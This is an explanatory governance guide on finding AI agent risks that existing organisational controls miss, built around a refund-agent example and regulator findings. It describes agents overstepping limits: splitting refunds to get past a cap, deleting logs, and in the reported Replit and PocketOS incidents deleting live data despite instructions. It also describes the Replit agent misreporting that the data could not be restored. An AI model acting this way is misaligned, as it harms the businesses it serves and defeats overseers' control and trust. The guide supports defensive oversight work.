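# Finding the AI agent risks that an organisation's existing policies and controls miss

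## What the mapping is meant to find

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal, with limited human involvement. Organisations now use agents to answer customers, reconcile accounts and close IT tickets, often under policies and safeguards that they wrote for employees and ordinary software. Evans, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, a guide that the law firm MinterEllison published for Australian directors on 1 April, turn that mismatch into a question for boards. "What new risks introduced by agentic AI", a director might ask, "are outside the scope of our existing policies, processes and controls?" (Agentic AI is the usual name for systems built from one or more agents.)

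Mapping an organisation's agents, risks and controls against one another is one way to answer that question. Read literally, the question is a little too narrow because it covers only new risks. An old risk can do just as much damage if its safeguard stops working once an agent does the job, and Evans and colleagues go on to advise boards to map both kinds. The mapping therefore has to find every agent risk, new or old, that existing controls fail to contain.

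Directors have a legal interest in what the mapping finds. Evans and colleagues write that Australian law will generally make an organisation liable for what its AI systems do, even when no human gave an explicit instruction. According to the Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI*, courts have yet to test the position fully, but they will probably treat an agent as part of the company's IT systems. If they do, a company could not disown its agent as it might disown a rogue employee.

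### One refund, handled three ways

No single definition of an agent is generally accepted. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from the French data protection regulator, counts around ten definitions in the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026). But their common core is fairly clear. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes it as some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets. Agents act through tools, which are functions or systems they can call, such as a database, email account or payment service.

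A hypothetical example shows how AI agents differ from older technology. A customer emails a retailer to say that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back.

A chatbot would give the retailer only text, such as a summary of the refund policy or a draft reply. An employee would read the draft, decide whether to pay and issue any refund.

With fixed automation, the customer fills in a form. A program looks up the order number, compares the purchase date with the returns period and the price with a limit, and pays the refund if every test passes. All other requests go into a queue for staff. The same form always produces the same result, and somebody at the retailer wrote down every path in advance.

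A refund agent starts from a goal, such as resolving the complaint in line with the refund policy. It reads the email, searches the order database, assesses the customer's account of the damage, calls the payment service and writes back, working out the order of these steps as it goes. If the payment service rejects the refund, fixed automation would stop or follow a path that someone had written for rejections. The agent may instead try a corrected amount, another order number or two smaller payments. Some of these attempts would be sensible, but others would defeat the purpose of the rejection.

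Evans and colleagues regard autonomy as the critical difference, meaning how far an agent decides its own steps without human approval. A second difference is the underlying technology. In *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), COSO, the American committee behind a standard internal control framework, contrasts generative AI with the rule-based bots that its earlier guidance covered. Those bots follow static logic, while generative AI is probabilistic and can produce errors that sound confident. COSO therefore advises organisations to treat its output as a claim that needs checking.

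For the retailer, this changes who or what catches a mistake. The employee who issues the refund can catch a mistake in the chatbot's draft, and the automation can only follow paths that the retailer has tested. With the agent, most refunds may go out without an employee checking them and without a complete set of paths for the retailer to test. The Governance Institute of Australia observes that governance for generative AI was based on the assumption that people would review the systems' output, and that agents undermine this assumption.

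Most agents in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy, according to IMDA, and human involvement ranges from approving every action to reviewing records afterwards. Product names are a poor guide to what belongs in the mapping. For example, a "chatbot" that can call the payment service and choose when to do so should be included.

### Policies, controls and the risk left over

A policy is a written rule on what people or systems in the organisation may do, such as "Every supplier payment needs a second approval". A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted event; a policy alone does none of these. The control that enforces the payment policy might be a setting in the payment software that holds each transfer until a second manager approves it.

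The meaning of "control" varies. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, the US Government Accountability Office's manual for federal agencies, counts policies and procedures as controls, but keeps the term "control activities" for actions that specifically mitigate a risk. The narrower sense is more useful for agents. An employee may follow a staff handbook out of habit or fear of dismissal, but the handbook has no effect on an agent until somebody turns it into an instruction, a permission or a block in software. An instruction is the weakest of these. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in its prompt.

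Firms do rely on policies where they need controls. APRA (2026), Australia's prudential regulator, reviewed a group of large banks, insurers and pension fund trustees in late 2025. One concern was staff using AI tools outside approved control frameworks. In many cases, the firms relied mainly on policy or on detecting such use afterwards, with no enforceable technical restriction. This is only indirect evidence about agents, because it concerns employees' use of AI tools in general, but a firm with no technical block on its own staff is unlikely to have a good one for software acting on their behalf.

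APRA's complaint is based on the difference between preventive and detective controls. A preventive control stops an event before it happens, as the hold on transfers does. A detective control reveals the event afterwards, for example when an accountant compares the bank statement with the invoices at month end and finds a payment that nobody ordered. The 2025 edition of the US manual newly emphasises preventive controls, and GAO wants managers to prioritise them. Detection is useful only if someone can still act on what it finds, and an agent can repeat an error many times before month end.

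Either kind of control can fail in its design or its operation. Design effectiveness is whether a control would stop or reveal the event if it worked as described. If the second approval applies only above a set amount, and the software lets a clerk split one large invoice into two small ones, the design is weak however careful the approving manager is. Operating effectiveness is whether the control does work as described, judged by evidence of its use. A well-designed control can still fail if the manager approves forty payments in a minute without opening an invoice. A careful reader could spot the split-invoice problem in the control's description, but would need the approval log to find the manager's carelessness.

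The same two tests, of design and operation, apply when an agent makes the payment or accounting entry. COSO gives the example of an agent that reconciles accounts and posts an entry by itself only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception arises. The control's design sends everything else to a person. COSO also calls for sampling after any change to the threshold, which provides evidence of how the control operates in practice.

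A risk register is the organisation's list of recognised risks, with their owners and controls. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied. Some always remains because, according to GAO, internal control can give reasonable but not absolute assurance. Whether the residual risk is tolerable depends on the risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the board has agreed to accept. For example, a board might accept small losses from honest mistakes in supplier payments but no payments to fictitious suppliers. The residual risk is the loss of each kind that is still likely when the second approval and the month-end check are both operating.

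### Amplified risks, new risks and control gaps

An amplified risk is one that the organisation already recognises but that agents make more likely, larger, faster or harder to detect. Most companies already worry about excessive access rights, for example. Evans and colleagues describe an agent authorised to book travel that may also have the technical access to approve expenses or reassign budgets, unless someone explicitly defines its limits.

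A new risk is a risk that no entry in the existing risk register describes and that nobody had in mind when designing the existing controls. Evans and colleagues offer the case of an agent with instructions to reduce customer waiting times, which begins cancelling unresolved tickets. Newness in this sense is relative to one organisation's register, so a risk can be new at one company and merely amplified at another. (IMDA, for one, regards the underlying risks of agents as familiar.)

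A control gap is a risk that no existing control prevents, or detects in time to keep the harm within the accepted limit. If an agent pays the same invoices twice every night and the accountant checks payments only at month end, the company may well have a gap, even though this control will eventually find the error.

Whether a risk is new and whether existing controls cover it are separate questions, so all four combinations can occur. The table below illustrates them with invented controls. Its last case adapts an example from IMDA, in which a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold.

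| | An existing control holds the risk | No existing control holds it in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amplified risk | The travel agent has access to expense approvals, but the software blocks any approval from the account that made the booking. | The payment agent pays invoices twice each night, and the accountant finds out at month end. |
| New risk | The support agent cancels tickets to cut waiting times, but the ticket system reopens any ticket until the customer confirms a solution. | The support agent promises refunds that the revenue agent blocks, and nobody compares promises with payments. |

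The payment agent's double payments are probably the easiest of the four to overlook. The register already lists duplicate payments with a control beside them, so a reviewer who reads only the register will see nothing missing.

The ticket system's reopening rule was designed to guard against careless staff, but it also happens to cover a new risk by restraining an agent. Because nobody has recorded this, another team could remove the rule during an upgrade and open a gap without noticing. When the mapping finds a control like this, the register should list it against the new risk, and somebody should test it for that purpose.

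### The steps, and who does the work

Four parties share the work. The business owner is the manager accountable for the process in which the agent operates. The risk function sets the method and challenges the owner's answers. Internal audit, which is independent of both, examines the evidence and reports to the board. The board sets the risk appetite and decides whether the result is good enough.

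| Step | What it produces | Who does the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List the agents and describe what each can do | An inventory with an owner, a goal, tools and permissions for every agent | Business owners; the risk function looks for omissions |
| Expose what each existing control assumes | A list of controls that may not work when an agent does the task | Business owners with the risk function |
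| Identify amplified risks, including those that appear when an agent's behaviour changes after approval | Fresh ratings for existing register entries | Business owners; the risk function challenges the ratings |
| Identify new risks | Additional register entries | The risk function with business owners and technical staff |
| Match risks to controls and decide what to do | A map of covered risks and control gaps, with the residual risk and a decision for each | Business owners propose; the risk function challenges; the board takes decisions that exceed the agreed appetite |
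| Test whether the controls work | Evidence of design and operating effectiveness | Business owners test first; internal audit tests independently |
| Judge whether the controls are sufficient | A decision to continue, restrict or stop | The board |

This division follows the usual pattern for internal control. GAO makes management responsible for the design, implementation and operating effectiveness of controls, under the supervision of an oversight body. Business owners therefore cannot leave the mapping to the risk function. They also know things the risk function does not, such as which approvals staff routinely give without checking.

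The independent checks may be the weak point. APRA expects risk functions and internal audit to have the skills and tools to assess agentic workflows themselves. It found that many lacked them, and that assurance often lagged behind AI deployment. An organisation in that position will probably need outside specialists for the testing step, at least for a while.

Other published sequences are similar. Sherman, in *COSO Releases Guidance on Generative AI*, summarises COSO's roadmap: establish accountability, inventory the uses of AI, assess the risks, design controls, communicate policies, then monitor and adapt. Evans and colleagues start with a health check of the organisation's existing AI governance, then classify agents on five dimensions, and then turn to risks, firm limits and guardrails. The table's main addition is the second step, which treats the assumptions behind existing controls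 as a separate task. A team that skips this step tends to rate a risk as handled because the register shows a control beside it, and the double payments then go through.

The steps also need repeating, because an earlier finding may no longer hold after an agent gains a tool or the supplier updates the underlying model. COSO recommends "living" risk registers, which the organisation updates whenever models, data sources or configurations change instead of waiting for the annual review.

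## Listing the agents and describing what each can do

The mapping starts with an inventory, because nobody can check the controls on an agent that nobody has listed. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at large companies and found near-universal agreement on this. "You have to start with a catalog," one of them said, "because the rest is very complex." (Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.)

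Financial regulators are starting to ask for inventories too. APRA has called for them, and MLex (2025) reported that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, in draft guidelines, expected one covering the whole firm. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the authority issued the final version, which covers AI agents, on 7 October 2026. The first requirements take effect a year later.

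### Where to look

No single record lists every agent. Companies keep most records to track people, purchases and devices, so an agent may appear in only one record or in none.

| Source | What it can find | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement records | Agents that the organisation bought as products | Free tools, home-made scripts and agents that staff build inside software the organisation already pays for |
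| Accounts and access keys | Agents with their own credentials | Agents that work under an employee's login |
| Network logs | Traffic from company devices to known AI providers | Personal devices, home networks and models that run on a laptop |
| Settings inside purchased software | Built-in agents and agents that staff have built there | Software that nobody has checked, and features that the supplier adds later |
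| Staff disclosure | What each agent is for, and agents on personal accounts | Anything staff forget or prefer to hide |

Procurement records are the easiest place to start, but they are more useful for finding suppliers than agents. CloudEagle, a software vendor, points out that creating an agent inside an existing platform involves no purchase. It may not involve a new consent request either, because an administrator approved the platform's access months earlier. But the agent usually has a credential, such as an access key, service account or bot user. The team should therefore export every non-human credential from the company's identity system and main applications, then check what uses each one.

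This search will miss many agents that employees build for themselves. Elsayed and Jones report that company agents usually run under their creator's account, so the access records may show only the employee.

Network logs can fill part of that gap, but Obsidian Security's *The AI Agents Your Security Tools Can’t See* notes that they cover only traffic that passes through a managed network. Even for that traffic, the log shows an encrypted connection but not which program opened it (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). Looking for agent-like behaviour on the laptop is not enough either, because ordinary software also connects to remote services and runs commands.

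Canale and Soulis tested agent detection on one Windows workstation with 12 artificial agents. They also ran "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to a non-AI service. Two simple behaviour-based rules wrongly flagged every twin as an agent. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the service at the other end, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. However, it detected an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. The test is too small to show which detector a company should buy, but it suggests that a single scan does not produce a reliable inventory.

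For agents inside purchased software, the administrator's console is usually the best evidence. Okta's *AI agent discovery*, a product manual, describes collecting agent records, including each agent's owner and permissions, from platforms such as Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio, but someone has to connect each platform first. IMDA reports that the drug company MSD confines agents built into purchased software to that software's own environment by default. This limits the damage from any agents MSD overlooks.

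Staff can explain what an agent is for, which can't be reliably learned from any of the technical sources, but they need a reason to come forward. In *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, Markovic (2026) reports on Amazon Web Services' interviews with 154 executives. Some of their organisations still review work that takes days as if it were a six-month IT programme. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI. A short form and an amnesty will probably uncover more agents than a threat of discipline.

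The last step is to compare the lists, checking that every live credential has an entry in the inventory and that every entry matches something that exists. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends repeating this comparison periodically and denying access to any agent or key that is not in the registry. Blocking would bring owners forward quickly, since their agents would stop working, but a company that has never kept a list should search for its existing agents and keys first, or it will break legitimate processes.

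### How common unapproved agents are

Surveys from 2026 suggest that unapproved agents are common, although much of the evidence comes from companies that sell products to find or control them. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. Token Security, which sells agent discovery software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of the respondents, 82% said their organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened several times. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Unapproved agents appeared most often in internal automation and scripts.

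These answers don't fully support the press release's headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. The respondents had found the agents they reported, which partly shows that their searches worked, and an organisation that never searches would report none.

Other surveys measured different things. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the agent security company Zenity, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that 21.1% could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The sample was 750 enterprise leaders, according to IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents*. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers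 and includes comments from an executive at the security vendor Illumio. About a quarter of respondents had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval. Although 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Two other figures deserve less weight here. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents, but its footnote leads to a 2025 Microsoft-commissioned survey of data security professionals, not of employees in general. In Okta's own survey for *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval, but many of those tools may have been chatbots rather than agents.

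The true share of unapproved agents is therefore uncertain, and a board has reason to be suspicious of a first search that finds none.

### Two ways to describe an agent

A list of names says little about risk, so each entry needs a description that allows comparison with other agents. Evans and colleagues propose five dimensions:

- **Function** is what the agent is for, from a single well-defined task to a complex process that requires judgement.
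- **Predictability** is how consistent and explainable its behaviour is.
- **Operating environment** is how controlled and complex its surroundings are. An agent that deals with customers carries a different risk from one in a closed internal system.
- **Scope** is the systems and data that it can access.
- **Autonomy** runs from recommending actions for a person to decide on, through acting within boundaries under human monitoring, to deciding and acting independently.

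IMDA instead uses two separate scales from the World Economic Forum. An agent's action space is everything it can technically do with its tools and permissions. It grows as the agent moves from a sealed test environment to internal systems and then to external ones, and from reading data to changing it. An agent that can operate a computer and browser has an especially large action space, because it can do almost anything a person could do with them.

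Autonomy, the other scale, depends on whether the agent must follow a detailed procedure or may use its own judgement, and on how closely people are involved. IMDA gives four levels of human involvement. The refund examples are invented.

| Level of human involvement | What the person does | With refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | An employee approves each lookup, reply and payment |
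| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | An employee approves each payment and can take over the conversation |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or handles failures | An employee approves only refunds above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the task but may audit it later | An employee checks a sample of refunds the next day |

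IMDA uses software engineering agents to show how the scales differ. One agent can search and read any file on its own initiative but cannot change anything. Another can modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. A single rating might put both in the middle, although their risks differ. The first cannot damage a file even if it judges poorly, while the second may be safe only if the approver pays attention.

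The five dimensions can hide this kind of difference. "Scope: payment system" could describe an agent that looks up payments or one that makes them. IMDA's two scales, however, do not show whether an agent deals with the public or how consistently it behaves. IMDA covers some of this in a separate list of risk factors, along with whether an action is easy to reverse. The best description probably uses the five dimensions as headings and, under "scope", states for each tool whether the agent can read or write and whether anyone can undo the result.

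The list also needs more than one autonomy entry per agent, because an agent's autonomy can vary by task. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, lets its IT support agent reset passwords without an engineer. The agent needs an engineer's approval to correct the links between systems, and it may not touch security settings at all. Dayos set these levels by scoring each type of request for severity, reversibility and how feasible human review would be.

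### The refund agent's card

The practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted a standard card for every agent, something like a nutrition label. It would name the owner and developer, list the agent's inputs, abilities and connections, and include evidence of least privilege, meaning that the agent has only the access it needs. A card for the hypothetical retailer's refund agent might look like this:

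| Entry | Refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| Business owner | Head of customer service |
| Function | Assesses refund requests and pays those that meet the refund policy |
| Instructions | Follow the refund policy and reduce waiting times |
| Workload | 2,000 requests a day, averaging $80 |
| Predictability | Limited: similar complaints may get different answers |
| Operating environment | Customer-facing: the agent acts on emails from outside the company |
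| Can read | Customer emails and order records |
| Can write to | Payment system and ticket system |
| Reversibility | Staff can reopen a ticket easily but may not recover a refund |
| Autonomy, refunds up to $200 | Agent operates, human observes |
| Autonomy, refunds above $200 | Agent operates, human approves |
| Model | Supplied by an outside provider |
| Evidence of least privilege | Not yet checked |

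The requests add up to $160,000 a day. The $200 threshold applies to each refund separately, so 2,000 refunds at that amount would cost $400,000. The card also shows that the same agent reads emails from strangers and can pay out money. Neither fact would be obvious from an inventory entry that read "customer service assistant".

### Why permissions matter more than purpose

The unchecked entry at the bottom of the card may be the most important one. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives an agent permission to change files almost anywhere so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete logs even though that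 was never part of its purpose.

The retailer needs to find out where the refund agent's $200 threshold is enforced. If the payment system rejects any larger refund that lacks an employee's approval, the threshold restricts the agent's action space. If the threshold appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent is technically able to pay much more and stays within the limit only if it follows them. The project proposal would probably describe both arrangements in the same words, so the team should take the agent's permissions from the payment system's settings instead.

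Another reason to check is that an agent can inherit the access of the person who sets it up. A healthcare practitioner told Elsayed and Jones how somebody with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who doesn't have that access. The colleague could then reach the records through the agent. Similarly, if a finance manager set up the refund agent under her own login, it might be able to pay suppliers as well as customers.

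There is some evidence that agents' actual permissions often differ from the intended ones. In the survey that Zenity commissioned, 53% of organisations said their agents occasionally or sometimes exceeded intended permissions. In most of these cases, the agent presumably had wider access than intended.

The card should still state the agent's purpose. The purpose gives some idea of which permitted actions the agent is likely to attempt, and it is the standard for judging whether the agent has more access than it needs. If an agent's purpose is to issue refunds, and that doesn't require the ability to pay suppliers, the agent's owner should have that permission removed from the agent.

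### When to classify an agent again

A card describes an agent on one date. Evans and colleagues advise reassessment whenever any of the five dimensions changes materially, particularly autonomy, scope or environment. In practice, it is easier to watch for specific events. Any of these five should reopen the card:

| Change | Example for the refund agent | What to reassess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tool | The retailer connects it to the gift card system | Action space and reversibility |
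| Wider permission | The retailer raises the $200 threshold | Action space and autonomy |
| New model | The provider replaces the model | Predictability |
| New users | Business customers start using it, or another agent starts sending it requests | Operating environment |
| Less human approval | Employees check refunds above $200 afterwards instead of approving them first | Autonomy |

The retailer makes most of these changes itself, so it can make the reassessment part of its normal change process. For example, IT could refuse to issue a new access key until the business owner has updated the card. A model change is harder to detect because the provider may make it without telling anyone, and it can alter the agent's behaviour even though the agent's permissions stay the same. Evans and colleagues recommend contracts that require AI vendors to give notice of changes.

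Other agents count as users too. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent whose permissions the organisation checks only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output and trust its actions. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow can then modify contracts and approve payments. Each card should also have an expiry date, because each event in such a history may look too minor to trigger a review.

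### How the list goes wrong

A team that combines several sources will almost certainly list some agents more than once. The refund agent could appear as a supplier contract, as an access key and in the ticket system's console. If the team treats these as three agents, it may restrict one and believe that it has dealt with the risk. The team can also mistake two agents for one if they share a key. IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity, which helps to prevent both mistakes.

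Some agents do duplicate the work of existing ones, and Elsayed and Jones found that companies worried about this. For example, two departments might each build a refund agent based on a different reading of the policy. The inventory should then show which agent is authoritative, and somebody should retire the other.

A missing owner is a more serious problem, because nobody is responsible for answering questions about the agent or shutting it down. In the Zenity survey, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer was between 26% and 50% of agents. Raghu Nandakumara, the Illumio executive whom Zorz quotes, argues that an agent without a named owner should not be in production. The owner should be an individual rather than a department, because people in a department can each forget about the agent without anyone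 noticing.

Owners also change jobs, and their agents may keep running without them. In the survey that Token Security paid for, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and many agents kept their permissions and credentials long after their intended use ended. When an employee leaves, the manager should reassign or retire that person's agents at the same time as closing the email account.

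Some agents create other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators cannot always see these sub-agents. Canale and Soulis note that agents also leave behind scripts and automations, some of which are agents themselves. In their mathematical model, the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially once agents' creations reproduce faster than the organisation retires them. This result depends on the model's assumptions and is not based on measurements of a real company, but it shows how an annual count of agents and tools could fall far behind.

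The list can stay manageable if temporary helpers don't get their own cards. Suppose the refund agent creates a helper to examine a photograph of a broken kettle. If the helper disappears when the task ends, it is enough for the refund agent's card to state what kinds of helper it may create and what access they receive. If the helper remains, it needs its own card, owner and credential. The Australian Signals Directorate would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, or from making unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. With that record, the retailer can trace the helper's access back to the refund agent and revoke that access.

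## Finding what existing controls assume

A card shows what an agent can do. The next step is to work out what each control meant to restrain it depends on. Descriptions of controls rarely include this. "A supervisor reviews refunds every Friday" would be an acceptable entry in most risk registers, but the review works only if one supervisor can read a week's refunds and the staff who issued them can explain the odd ones. Nobody wrote these conditions down because they were usually true of human staff.

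In an article quoted in IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence*, Daniel Popovski, an adviser at the Governance Institute of Australia, writes that most governance frameworks assume predictable system behaviour, clear human oversight at decision points and bounded operating contexts. This seems right, but it is too broad to use on a single control, so a team checking the Friday review needs more specific questions.

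### The assumption test

Six assumptions account for most of the trouble:

| Assumption | Why a control may depend on it | What to ask about the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The actor is a person | A person has one job, one manager and usually one account | Whose account does the agent use, and what else uses it? |
| The actor works at human speed | Only so much can go wrong before the next check | How many times could the agent act before anyone looks? |
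| The actor understands the rule's purpose | People fill gaps in a rule by thinking about what it is for | Could the agent obey the wording and still cause the harm? |
| The actor fears sanction | The risk of dismissal or prosecution deters misconduct | What stops the agent if a penalty does not? |
| The actor behaves the same until a recorded change | Last year's test still describes today's behaviour | What could alter the agent's behaviour without a change request? |
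| The actor leaves reasons a reviewer can follow | The reviewer can question an explanation | Can the reviewer confirm the agent's explanation from other records? |

Some of these assumptions are not always true of people, who also share passwords and invent excuses. But they are true often enough for the controls to work, because most employees are honest most of the time, and a dishonest one often works slowly enough for somebody to notice.

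To run the test, the business owner and the risk function take one control and write down which event it should stop or reveal, and how. They then go through the six assumptions, ignore any that the control doesn't depend on, and compare the rest with the agent's card. Finally, they decide whether the control would still stop or reveal the event.

Suppose the retailer requires staff to record a reason for every refund, and a supervisor reads a sample to find refunds that nobody had grounds to pay. This control depends heavily on the last assumption. If an employee writes "kettle cracked in transit", the supervisor can ask her how she knew. The refund agent will also record a reason, probably a better written one, but it may not reflect what led to the payment. The supervisor can still check whether the order exists and whether the customer sent a photograph. The retailer should therefore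 keep the control but tell supervisors to check the evidence and give the explanation little weight.

A false assumption matters only if the control relies on it. If the payment system sends refunds only to the card the customer paid with, it will refuse any other card whether the request comes from an employee, an agent or a thief. Controls like this usually pass the test. Controls that rely on someone to approve an action, review it or follow a rule need a closer reading, so a team with hundreds of controls should probably start with those, and with the agents that can move money or change data.

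### Six common controls

In an access review, a manager confirms every few months that each employee still needs the permissions on their account. The review assumes that only that employee uses the account. If a finance manager set up the refund agent under her own login, the reviewer sees her name, agrees that a finance manager needs to pay suppliers, and renews a permission that the agent can also use. Giving the agent its own account solves that problem, but a few months is still a long time to leave it with permissions it doesn't need. Employees tend to ignore such permissions, whereas an agent that meets an obstacle may try whatever is available.

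Separation of duties splits a sensitive task between two people, so that theft requires both to take part. One employee might approve a refund while another releases the money. This works because the two people judge independently and each has something to lose. The refund agent both approves and pays refunds of up to $200, which removes this separation. The retailer could add a second agent to check the first, but if both use the same model and read the same email, the same false story may well persuade them both, without any collusion. An employee, or a fixed rule that compares the refund with the order record, would be a more independent check.

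Spending limits rely on employees working at human speed and understanding what the limit is for. Suppose the retailer owes a customer $350 and the payment system rejects the refund because it is above $200. The agent could pay $175 twice. An employee could do the same, but she would know that the limit exists so that somebody looks at large refunds, and that she might lose her job for splitting one. The daily total was also capped only by the time an employee needs for each refund, and that cap disappears when an agent issues them. The retailer can replace it with explicit limits in the payment system on total refunds per order and per day.

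With change approval, IT tests and signs off each software change before release, and everyone assumes the software stays the same between approvals. That is reasonable for fixed automation, but the refund agent may behave differently after its provider replaces the model or someone rewrites a help page that the agent reads. Staff are unlikely to file a change request for a help page. Change approval is still useful for changes the retailer deliberately makes to the agent, but the retailer also needs to retest the agent regularly to catch changes in its behaviour that have other causes.

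Supplier checks have the same weakness, since a purchasing team typically examines a supplier before signing and perhaps once a year afterwards. They also assume that the supplier can explain its product. A questionnaire about data security and financial health won't show how the agent treats a customer who threatens to post a bad review, and the supplier may not know either, particularly if it built the agent on another company's model.

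A staff conduct policy depends on almost everything in the table, but most of all on employees understanding it and fearing sanction. They read it, sign it and know that a breach could get them dismissed. An agent can have the same text in its instructions, but it has no job to lose and may have a competing target. The Governance Institute of Australia argues that agents come to optimise narrowly for what an organisation measures and rewards most, and that commitments missing from the organisation's performance systems "will be ignored". The refund agent is instructed to follow the refund policy and reduce waiting times. Waiting time is easy to measure, and paying a doubtful claim is quicker than investigating it.

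The conduct policy still binds the people who build and own the agent. That gives them a reason to restrain it, but they need another way to do so.

### Why a written instruction is not a control

An incident from July 2025 shows what can happen when an instruction is the only restraint on an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to his posts on X, he had declared a code freeze, a period with no changes, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

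Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and said it should never have been possible. He added that Replit kept backups and offered a one-click restore. The company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code.

The two accounts agree that the agent was technically able to delete live data during the freeze. In many software companies, the release system enforces a freeze by rejecting changes, but Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. That would probably have been enough for a human contractor, who would understand why the client wanted a freeze and would want to be paid. Both of Masad's remedies replace the instruction with a technical restriction. The agent's false statement about recovery is also a reason not to rely on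 an agent's own account when investigating what it did.

A later case shows how little time a person may have to intervene. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, lost three months of customer data when an AI agent deleted it in nine seconds. Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed him. A manager reviewing a log would not have caught the deletion in time, whoever was at fault.

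These two anecdotes don't show how often agents disregard instructions. An agent may follow an instruction thousands of times, but the instruction alone is not a control. The control is the system that would refuse the action if the agent ignored the instruction. For the refund agent's $200 threshold, that should be the payment system. If nobody can name such a system, the register should list the instruction as a policy and show the control as missing.

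Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad attempts, and because some requirements, such as being polite to customers, are hard to enforce any other way. The retailer can tolerate an occasional rude email more easily than a deleted order database.

### What APRA found at large financial firms

The best regulatory evidence on how well existing controls work for AI is APRA's April 2026 letter to industry, which reports on the regulator's review of selected large banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees. These firms have well-funded risk functions and years of experience with supervision, so other organisations probably have the same weaknesses. Besides commenting on boards, the letter describes five weaknesses that match the assumptions above fairly closely.

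The most direct match is in access, where APRA found that identity and access management had not yet adjusted to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents". APRA expects strong management of privileged access (the accounts that can do the most damage) and controls over agentic and autonomous workflows.

The test also applies to the firms' reliance on policy to stop staff using unapproved AI tools. This example shows that a written rule can be a weak restraint even on people, who understand its purpose and fear punishment.

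The volume and speed of AI-assisted software development were straining the controls over changes and releases. This breaks the assumption of human speed in a different way, because people still approve the changes but have far more of them to approve. APRA also saw gaps in change management for the AI systems themselves and weak monitoring of model behaviour after deployment.

Supplier contracts often lagged behind practice. APRA saw limited evidence of specific terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes to data handling. Without a term on model updates, a firm may have no right to be told about a change that makes its last test obsolete. Some firms also depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and few had robust contingency plans or had tested how they would switch providers. AI built into purchased software added to these problems because firms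 could not always see which models or subcontractors it relied on.

The last weakness was in assurance, meaning the independent checking of controls. Firms relied on point-in-time and sample-based methods, which APRA considers ill suited to probabilistic models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time". A test in March is good evidence about March. It is good evidence about September only if the system has stayed the same, and few of the firms had continuous monitoring that would tell them. (How large a sample has to be is a separate problem.)

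APRA attributes part of this to a habit of treating AI risk as "just another technology". Most of the firms recognised that existing prudential standards applied to AI, but few had put working governance in place on that basis.

The letter is good evidence that these weaknesses exist at large, closely supervised firms, but it can't show how common they are across the economy. APRA chose the firms and does not say how many it chose. It also gives no counts for its findings, so "many" and "few" could mean quite different proportions from one finding to the next. Most of the findings concern AI in general, and only some mention agents.

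### When a rule does not cover agents at all

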